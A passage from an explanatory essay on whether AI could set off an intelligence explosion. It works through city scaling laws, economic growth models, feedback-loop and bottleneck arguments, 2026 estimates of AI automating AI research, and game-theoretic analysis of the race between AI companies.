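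Kirkley also calculated that the best possible method would need about two decades of data from all 381 areas to tell apart theories whose exponents differ by 0.05. With data from a single city, it would need centuries or even millennia. No one will therefore be able to establish from San Francisco's economic record alone that the city is on a runaway curve of this kind.

Goff reports a study of 73 Swedish labor markets between 1990 and 2012 that gives some support to the idea that a city could take off by itself. At any given time, average wages were 9.4 percent higher for each doubling of population. Population growth did not predict higher wages later in most markets, but it did in the largest ones. Statisticians who questioned the usual methods still found that output in American and Brazilian cities rose more than in proportion to population, although patents in British cities did not.

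### What Bettencourt thinks now

In a 2026 interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape, Luis Bettencourt defended scaling with a theory of why it happens. Imagine a round town with area A. The cost of crossing it is proportional to its width, or A^(1/2). The number of people each inhabitant meets is proportional to density, N/A. If the benefits of meeting people just balance the cost of getting around, then

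N/A ∝ A^(1/2), so A ∝ N^(2/3) and N/A ∝ N^(1/3)

Meetings per person therefore rise as the cube root of population. A real city would jam at such densities, so it builds streets and highways, which in his full calculation reduce the exponent per head from 1/3 to 1/6. Total output should have an exponent of 7/6, or about 1.17. (Bettencourt and Carroll describe this as a 16 percent gain for each doubling, but it works out to 12 percent.) The measured exponent for American output in 2006, which Goff quotes from one of Bettencourt's papers, was 1.126, plus or minus 0.023, so the theory's prediction is somewhat too high.

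Bettencourt accepts that some of the effect may come from people choosing places that suit them. He also thinks cities change their inhabitants, because a specialist who can rely on many other people can become far better at one thing. He says similar patterns appear in ancient Rome and in Mexico before the Spanish arrived, where his colleagues measured monument building instead of wages. He concludes that cities are more fundamental than the difference between capitalism and socialism. If he is right, the advantages of large cities are poor evidence that capitalism in particular is driving the world toward superintelligence.

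The exponent of 7/6 depends on people moving around on a flat surface. Bettencourt says that networks on the internet have an exponent closer to 2, although people can do fewer kinds of things through them. He wondered whether a society made up only of AIs would have anything like space, and suggested that intelligence is always collective. An exponent of 2 would make growth explosive, since each doubling would take half as long as the last, but such a network would not need to be in any particular city.

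### Hanson's city-ularity

Robin Hanson's *Is The City-ularity Near?* makes fun of the idea that a city could take over the world, as he had earlier done with the idea that a company could do so with its tools. He starts with a serious point about land values. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, excluding buildings. It is valuable mainly because people want to be near the other people they expect to find there. The Earth has about 72,000 squares of land and sea the size of greater New York, and anyone who could create the same expectation in another one could sell the land for trillions. Yet most of New York's layout dates from the days of horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why the city works so well.

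Suppose some very clever people discover a mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a new one. Each improvement makes the city more attractive, which makes the next improvement more profitable, until everyone has moved there. The designers spend their trillions on a better theory and an even better city, and finally on a war machine with which they enslave the world. If this could happen, nothing would seem more important than making sure that friendly people find the theory first.

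Nobody worries that one city will suddenly take off by itself. Hanson's explanation is that cities work well because people have gotten a great many details right, and no single insight can supply them all. New technology makes better cities possible, but it arrives gradually, so no city suddenly becomes far better than the rest. Each change also has costs. Starting from nothing avoids some of them, but only helps if the designers already know which changes are good ideas. Hanson thinks minds are also huge structures whose parts depend on one another in intricate ways, so he expects them to improve bit by bit, and he doubts that any theory could make one mind vastly better all at once.

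This argument is convincing for cities. Shenzhen is probably the best counterexample, since it grew from a few hundred thousand people in 1980 to more than 17 million in 2020 after the Chinese government made it a special economic zone. But its planners relied on looser rules and on methods that had worked elsewhere, and Shenzhen did not pull far ahead of Shanghai or Tokyo.

The comparison with minds has held up less well. A modern AI system does have the many interlocking details that Hanson's comparison relies on, but no one has to work them out by hand. Engineers choose the general design of a network and give it an enormous amount of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts the text well. This one method improved translation, programming and mathematics at about the same time. City planners have no similar method, because they cannot quickly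 try out a huge number of versions of a city and keep the best one.

Hanson could accept all this and still doubt that one project will dominate. A comment under his post, apparently his own, allows for a few unusually "lumpy" innovations among the many small ones. General training may be one of these. But a general method can help everyone who knows it, so it produces a single winner only if the discoverer can keep it secret or use it much faster than anyone else.

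### Intelligence that grows like a city

Hanson compared minds with cities to argue that progress would be gradual. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who belong to a team at Google, make the comparison for a different purpose in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They think the idea of a single machine mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong". They expect billions of people and even more AI agents to form a society whose intelligence grows "like a city".

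They base this partly on history, arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came more from new ways of living and working together than from better individual brains. Language let people build on what others had learned, and writing let institutions preserve knowledge for longer than anyone's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding, or needing to understand, what they did for the whole economy.

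Their other evidence comes from inside AI models. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They found that this reasoning resembled an argument between several people with different points of view, who questioned and corrected each other. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. Training had rewarded the models only for correct answers, not for arguing with themselves.

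This is evidence about how reasoning works, but it doesn't show that power over AI will be widely shared. The arguing voices are all inside one model, which one company can own. A company could also run a million agents with different roles in its own data centers. That system would be a society in the researchers' sense, but also a single project that could pull ahead of everyone else.

Having many separate minds does not make an explosion slow, either. The 2007 growth equation describes a city of separate people, with no central mind, and its solution still goes to infinity. Someone who took the comparison literally could even use the equation to argue that a society of AIs would grow much faster than a human one. Bettencourt and colleagues took E/R to be about 20 years, because a child takes about that long to become a productive adult. For an AI agent, E would be the price of the hardware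 for one more copy, and R the yearly cost of running it. If the hardware costs as much as three years of running the agent, E/R is 3 years and, all else equal, the singularity would arrive in about a seventh of the time.

In practice, other things would not stay the same. Nobody has measured b for a society of AI agents. It might be well above 1 if the agents specialize and learn from one another, but if they are all copies with the same information, extra ones may add little. Evans and colleagues worry that people who expect one giant mind will make policies against a technology that may never exist. They want people to design institutions for a society of agents, with AI systems that check one another as branches of government do. But if a plural explosion can be fast, there may be very little time to build them.

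### AI's hubs

AI development is already concentrated in a few places. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google is based about 35 miles south in Mountain View. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train large models, is nearby in Santa Clara. The most important centers elsewhere include London, where Google DeepMind began, and Beijing and Hangzhou in China.

Money and talent were concentrated in Silicon Valley long before the AI boom. In 2006, according to Shalizi's figures, it produced about $77,000 per person, roughly five times as much as the poorest American metropolitan areas. But it had not pulled away from the rest of the economy, since Bridgeport–Stamford produced slightly more. And if the Bay Area is productive partly because gifted people move there, some of its gain is a loss to the places they left.

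The Bay Area also depends on other places for chips and computing power. A company in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, and many of the data centers are in places with cheaper land and electricity. A hub that tried to take off alone would still have to buy from outside suppliers, who could raise their prices or refuse to sell.

Ideas spread quickly inside the hub. California law voids most contracts that would stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one laboratory on Friday and start at another on Monday. This probably makes the region more inventive, but it makes it harder for any one company to stay far ahead.

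Ideas also leave the hub quickly. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI released its first GPT model based on it the following year. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept most of the method secret. About four months later, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a comparable model, R1, and explained how it was trained. Alibaba, also based in Hangzhou, made the QwQ-32B model that Evans and colleagues studied.

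If leading laboratories publish less and guard their models better, rivals may take longer to copy their work. But even a constant delay could matter more if research sped up. A four-month lead is small at the pace of 2024. If AI made research at the leading laboratory ten times as fast, it would make more than three years of progress at the old pace in those four months. Its rivals could keep up only if their own AI helped them copy faster too.

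## When growth that feeds on itself runs away

Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up is a question about growth, which economists have modeled for about seventy years. In one of their oldest results, reinvesting profits eventually produces no growth, which is a difficulty for Nick Land's argument.

### Capital on its own

In the model that Robert Solow published in 1956, capital (machines, buildings and tools) grows by whatever people save and shrinks as it wears out:

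dK/dt = s·Y − d·K

K is capital, Y is yearly output, s is the share of output that people save and invest, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. A common version sets Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3), where L is the number of workers. Doubling capital then raises output by only 26 percent, because there are no extra workers to run the new machines. Similarly, Böhm-Bawerk's fisherman gains a great deal from his first net but very little from his tenth.

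Suppose there is one unit of labor, people save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. An economy with one unit of capital produces 1 unit of output, invests 0.2 and loses 0.05, so it grows. At 8 units of capital, it produces 2, invests 0.4 and loses 0.4, so growth stops. If people save 40 percent, growth stops at about 23 units.

Machines that fully replace workers would remove this limit, since every new machine would also supply labor. If each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, saving a fifth of output adds 10 percent to the capital stock. Wear removes 5 percent, so the economy grows by 5 percent a year. This growth is exponential and doubles the economy every 14 years, but the growth rate stays constant. Trammell and Korinek, economists who reviewed the research on full automation, conclude that automating production would by itself raise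 the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up the transformation, but they are less sure that it could cause one alone.

Growth accelerates only if the return on each dollar rises as the economy gets bigger. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes growth as explosive when each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar, but a savings account does that too, and it grows only exponentially.

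New ideas can raise the growth rate. If someone invents a way for each machine to produce twice as much, growth in the example rises from 5 percent to 15 percent. Every factory can use the same design at once, so doubling both the machines and the stock of ideas more than doubles output. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), standard models of research generally produce explosive growth once an economy can build up its labor force by reinvesting, as it does with capital. Land's loop of profit and reinvestment can therefore run away, but only if the profits also fund new ideas quickly enough.

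### Three kinds of growth

The simplest way to describe "fast enough" is with one equation:

dA/dt = k · A^r

A is the stock of ideas, or the capability of an AI system. The constant k sets the initial speed, and r measures how strongly current capability helps produce more. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
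| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

All three cases involve positive feedback, but only r = 1.5 leads to a finite-time singularity, as the city equation did. After five years, the three would be hard to tell apart with any realistic measurement.

### When AI supplies the researchers

The exponent r depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for the production of ideas:

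dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is now the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers increases research output by 68 percent. The exponent β is positive when ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress gradually slows. In Jones's account, technology kept advancing at a steady rate because the number of researchers kept growing.

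AI could change this by doing the research itself. Suppose that A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C · A, where C is the amount of computing power. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = c · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Now r is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r rises from 0.5 with human researchers to 1.25 with AI ones. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or explode, and much of the later work builds on theirs.

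The usual test for whether λ exceeds β relies on history, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains. In Jones's equation, A grows at a steady rate only when more researchers exactly make up for harder ideas, and in that case

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

If software has improved faster than research effort has grown, λ is larger than β, and AI researchers should be able to keep progress accelerating. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, found that it probably has. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how the first systems to fully automate AI development might produce far better ones within months, even without new chips.

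Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used slightly different figures. They assumed that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds a year, so efficiency triples, and that research effort also triples each year. The ratio is then exactly 1, on the border between the two kinds of outcome, so a small error in either growth rate would change the answer.

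Software is only one of the loops. AI could also help design better chips, and the money it earns could pay for more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of being able to sustain acceleration by itself, chip technology about 65 percent and chip production about 80 percent. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines loops of this kind in one model. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. This is the best mathematical support accelerationists have, because part of the feedback in the model comes from higher output paying for more research.

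### How long one turn of the loop takes

These equations treat progress as continuous, but AI systems arrive one version at a time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out how much this matters. A howling loudspeaker also gets louder in steps, each lasting as long as the sound takes to reach the microphone, which is about a tenth of a second at 30 meters. In AI the steps can last months, because engineers have to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. The generation time is how long one full turn of the loop takes.

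If capability A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A², with time in years, it becomes infinite after one year. If improvements instead come once a year and each adds A², capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is very fast, but with a fixed time between improvements, capability is finite on every date, because only a finite number of improvements can happen before then and each adds a finite amount.

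A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink toward zero quickly enough. Generations that last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on take two years in total. Generations that last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on also get ever shorter, but would take forever in total. Forethought proves that growth in steps like these reaches a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability rises without limit. If the total is finite, adding the same small amount of capability each generation is enough.

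The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined such a process in 1985. AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, the speed becomes infinite after four years. But suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because making the chips takes time. After four years computers are only 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every month, so it still grows more than 4,000-fold each year.

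Growth can also be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity. If a system improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the third and so on, it will be about 310 times as capable after a year, but it will never become infinitely capable. Forethought considers this kind of growth more likely than a true singularity. Some feedback loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the program that gives it tools and instructions, but they affect a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements. Training a better model takes months, and inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

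In the path Forethought finds plausible, AI progress starts out exponential at human speed. It then accelerates as machines take over the research, settles into a much faster exponential once the generation time can't fall any further, and finally levels off. This might not be much safer than a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up stayed constant, companies would make a decade of progress every year.

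### What could slow it down

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that ideas have been getting harder to find in many fields. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but the research needed to sustain that pace grew eighteen-fold. Drug research has also become less productive. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to the approval of more than 40 new drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one.

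The finding that ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because a self-improving system would also have more and more researchers. The chip figures even pass the usual test for runaway growth. In those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose eighteen-fold, so the growth rate of transistors was about five times that of research effort. If transistors had been able to do the research, the feedback would easily have overcome the diminishing returns. But they could not, and the number of transistors is a poor measure of research ability.

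Tasks that resist automation are a more serious problem because they slow the whole project, and would do so even in a company staffed entirely by AIs. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a short "growth spurt". If training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one a hundred times as efficient, the total cost falls by slightly less than half, and further improvements to that process hardly reduce it. There are already signs of such bottlenecks. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

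Experiments may be the hardest task to speed up, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If people and experiments count equally, doubling the researchers without adding chips raises effective research effort by only 41 percent. In the earlier example, this halves the contribution of λ, so r falls from 1.25 to 0.875 and the explosion disappears. Better software would offset some of this drop by reducing the computing each experiment needs. Economists' attempts to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments have been inconclusive.

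Some improvements in software are also useful only on large computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the software and T is the computing power used in training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect unless T also rises. They also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because companies kept buying larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't need larger computers.

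More computing power requires money and electricity. A company that spent $100 billion a year and tripled its budget annually would be spending $73 trillion after six years, more than half of what the world produces today. Unless AI had greatly enlarged the economy by then, the tripling would have to stop. Local protests in the United States have already led companies to cancel projects, including at least 20 data centers in the first three months of 2026.

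### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, combines several of these obstacles into a general argument. He is willing to assume that machines could have general intelligence and approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim, so he thinks its defenders need very strong evidence and skeptics don't have to prove it impossible.

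Besides ideas getting harder to find, bottlenecks and physical limits, he cites measured performance. In fields such as chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, computing power has grown exponentially, but performance has improved only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds hard to believe.

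Whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means about 100 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly by its rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent are growing exponentially. Forethought points out that neither description is obviously the right one. This weakens Thorstad's argument but doesn't help his opponents much, because neither scale measures how good a program is at designing its successor.

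Thorstad is more persuasive when he examines his opponents' arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was Alan Turing, who he thought was only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it shows nothing about the returns after many rounds of self-improvement.

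In Nick Bostrom's model, the growth rate of machine intelligence equals skilled design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. With the numbers he chose, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He gives several reasons why improvement might stay easy, including that an AI might quickly absorb the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. The timetable looks even less plausible if each generation of AI takes time to produce, because infinitely many generations would have to fit into the last tenth of a month, which is about three days.

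Thorstad is less convincing when he suggests that software may already be close to as good as it can get. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. His definition of a singularity is also very demanding. A few years of research at ten times the old speed would not satisfy it, but might be enough to produce a superintelligence.

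### What history suggests

Thorstad's favorite cautionary example is a 1960 forecast by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. They fitted an accelerating curve to world population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Now, near the end of that year, the population is about 8.3 billion.

The forecast was wrong, but it extrapolated from a real pattern. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years, the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This cycle stopped when people in richer countries chose to have fewer children, so that extra wealth no longer led to more inventors. AI could restore the missing step, since a company with more money can buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them. So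 although the failed forecast is a good reason to distrust extrapolation, it is only weak evidence that growth can never accelerate again.

In "Economics of the Singularity" (2008), Robin Hanson instead described the same history as a series of steady exponential eras separated by sudden jumps. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every thousand years or so after they began farming, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Each jump made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. Another jump of that size would make the world economy double every few weeks or months, and Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause.

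His pattern resembles Forethought's path, in which growth accelerates for a while and then settles into a faster exponential. But the pattern rests on only two jumps, and nobody has good data on the prehistoric economy. It also doesn't explain what caused the jumps, so it gives no basis for predicting whether another is coming.

### AI research in 2026

Better chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades without causing an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that AI may be different because it could do much more of the work itself. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models.

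Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult moments in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues describe the second result as Claude *beating* the humans 64 percent of the time, which is a stronger claim. People have often considered choosing the next step a matter of taste, so this is some evidence against the view that taste will remain a human bottleneck.

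But even if that 26 percent of the work took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the company would get through its research only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the work they still lead, so the real figure should be higher. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

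Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether feedback of this strength could sustain itself. They used an index that combines an AI system's results on many tests into one score, and multiplied three numbers:

strength of the loop = return to research × extra research per point of the index × points gained from better software

The return to research is the ratio λ/β, which they took to be 1. Software gains about 6.5 points each time it becomes 2.7 times as efficient. If each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive, the product of the return to research, the points gained and the productivity gain per point is above 1, and progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

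Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, scores 16 points higher than a model the company released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over those 16 points, the gain is 9 percent per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. A loop of that strength would eventually more than double the pace of progress, but it would not keep progress accelerating.

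The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They also mention an estimate that AI software as a whole becomes ten times as efficient each year, instead of three. If research effort still triples each year, their formula gives:

| Software efficiency per year | Research twice as productive | Research four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
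| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The loop sustains itself only in the bottom-right case, which combines a high estimate of software progress with a figure that is probably exaggerated. But all four numbers are averages over more than a year, and recent improvements have probably helped research more than early ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

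### Fast research and slow GDP

Even if AI is changing research quickly, little of that change shows up in the economy. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centers had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. Much of the money goes to imports, which add nothing to American output. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

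Furman's estimate and Anthropic's measure different things. The 0.3 percent is the effect of constructing and equipping buildings, and it would be much the same if the computers inside were useless. The 26 percent is a share of the work at one company, whose research staff are a tiny part of the American workforce. Even if their research became ten times as fast, GDP would barely change until other companies used the results.

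Other companies have been slow to do so. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Some benefits also never appear in GDP, such as the value people get from a free chatbot.

A deeper reason may be that software is easy to test automatically, so AI companies can train their models on it very effectively. It is much harder to check whether a hospital is well run or a sales strategy is wise. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI, from *broad* ones, which help with most other work. The research loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could improve explosively at writing and optimizing AI software while remaining fairly ordinary at running a business.

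The small effect on GDP is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, but stronger evidence against the idea that the whole economy is already accelerating toward a singularity. A smaller version of the economic loop is already running inside AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year and helps pay for chips and researchers. But investors who expect much larger profits later fund most of the companies' spending. The loop depends on investors continuing to expect those profits, as in Land's account of how asset prices let the future act on the present.

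### The forecast for 2027

METR's estimate led some forecasters to expect powerful AI much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, which had published a scenario called "AI 2027". Even the most bullish of them had recently given such a system only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They now also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

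This is a large change to base mainly on one estimate, and METR's range is wide. If 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI, then AI is making research about 1.2 times as fast at the low end of that range and about 2.4 times as fast at the high end. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks the forecasters should have reacted months earlier to what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress.

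The arrival of such a researcher would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues treat the two as separate events, whereas I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. A company could replace every human researcher and still find that each new idea was harder to find than the last, or that its AI researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments. But full automation would remove the human bottleneck, so the weakness of the loop in 2026 would no longer be a good guide to its strength. Progress would then depend far more on how many experiments the company's chips could run and how quickly it could train each new model.

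## Whether rivalry between companies and states makes superintelligence inevitable

AI can keep speeding up AI research only while companies fund it. People could in principle decide to stop, but many accelerationists think competition prevents this in practice. They argue that a company that holds back loses customers and investors to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back puts its security at risk. So everyone carries on, even those who would prefer everyone to stop, and eventually someone builds a superintelligence. Unlike Nick Land's theory, which requires capital to be some kind of mind, this argument assumes only that competitors act in their own interest.

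### Technological determinism

Allan Dafoe, who now leads work on the safety and governance of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, developed a general version of the argument when he was an academic. At the time, most scholars in his field rejected technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives changes in society. Some writers of the 1960s to 1980s had described technology almost as if it had a will. Later historians who studied the development of bicycles and airplanes in detail found dead ends, competing designs and many human decisions.

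Dafoe wanted to explain the larger patterns that this close-up view leaves out. Farming, for example, spread across most of the world even though it probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. He attributes such patterns to competition. A group that adopts a useful technology gains an advantage, and its neighbors must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. In a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Dafoe answered a saying popular among opponents of determinism, that technology only opens a door, by adding that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

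Some statistical evidence supports this. According to a summary on PoliSciData, countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among many states than when a few dominate, and the changes in power come before the changes in adoption. But adopting a technology that already works is much easier than inventing one. The finding suggests that superintelligence would spread quickly among rival states once it existed, but it is weaker evidence about whether anyone will build it.

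### Is the future already written?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human jobs, make a bolder claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

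Barnett and colleagues draw much of their evidence from simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminum. British and German engineers each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

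These examples show that when many people are looking for the same thing, it makes little difference if one of them gives up. This is relevant to AI, where DeepSeek quickly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model. But a list of technologies with two inventors includes only technologies that somebody invented, so it doesn't show how many possible technologies people never developed.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago answers Mechanize with cases of that kind. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collects more examples from premodern societies and concludes that technology could have developed along more paths than people tend to assume.

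Wheeled transport eventually reached Mexico with the Spanish conquest. Wheels were not the reason the Aztecs lost, but the episode fits Dafoe's argument reasonably well, because it shows that a society can go centuries without inventing something and then meet another society that has invented it.

"Inevitable" might mean that superintelligence will arrive eventually, or that nobody can delay it by much. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. A thirty-year delay would be short compared with the history of a civilization, but it would give people thirty more years to work out how to control superintelligence.

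Drago also points out that Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and he asks why anyone needs to recruit for something inevitable. Karl Marx had the same difficulty, since he thought the laws of history made revolution inevitable but wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. Barnett and colleagues have the reasonable answer that the outcome may be inevitable even if its date isn't fixed. But then their choices affect when it happens, and they are partly responsible for the consequences.

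### A game for two companies

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back. Each cell in this table gives A's profit in billions of dollars, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

If company B holds back, company A earns 9 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A earns 3 by racing and nothing by holding back. A earns 3 more by racing in either case, and B is in the same position, so both race and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, is for both companies to race.

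The inevitability argument assumes that the real world has payoffs like these. But changing them can change the equilibrium:

| Change to the game | If the rival holds back: hold / race | If the rival races: hold / race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 9 | 0 / 3 | Both race |
| Inspectors catch a company that races alone, so it earns 5 instead of 9 | 6 / 5 | 0 / 3 | Both hold back, or both race |
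| Any company that races pays 4 in liability | 6 / 5 | 0 / −1 | Both hold back |
| Both racing at once risks disaster, so that outcome is worth −2 instead of 3 | 6 / 9 | 0 / −2 | One races and the other holds back |

Inspections make an agreement worth keeping, but only for a company that expects its rival to keep it too. Liability works even if the companies don't trust each other. If the companies fear disaster only when both race, the more cautious one drops out and the bolder one races alone. If they also feared what a lone racer might do, the payoff of 9 for racing alone would fall too, and once it was below the 6 each gets when both hold back, both could hold back. But a company that expects its rival's AI to ruin it anyway has nothing to gain by holding back.

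Repeating the original game can help too. Suppose each company holds back as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has raced. Cheating gains a company an extra 3 now but loses it 3 in every later round. Holding back is worthwhile if the company values a dollar in the next round at least half as much as a dollar today. Ordinary price agreements between companies survive this way. A race to superintelligence may be different, because the winner might get so far ahead that there is no next round.

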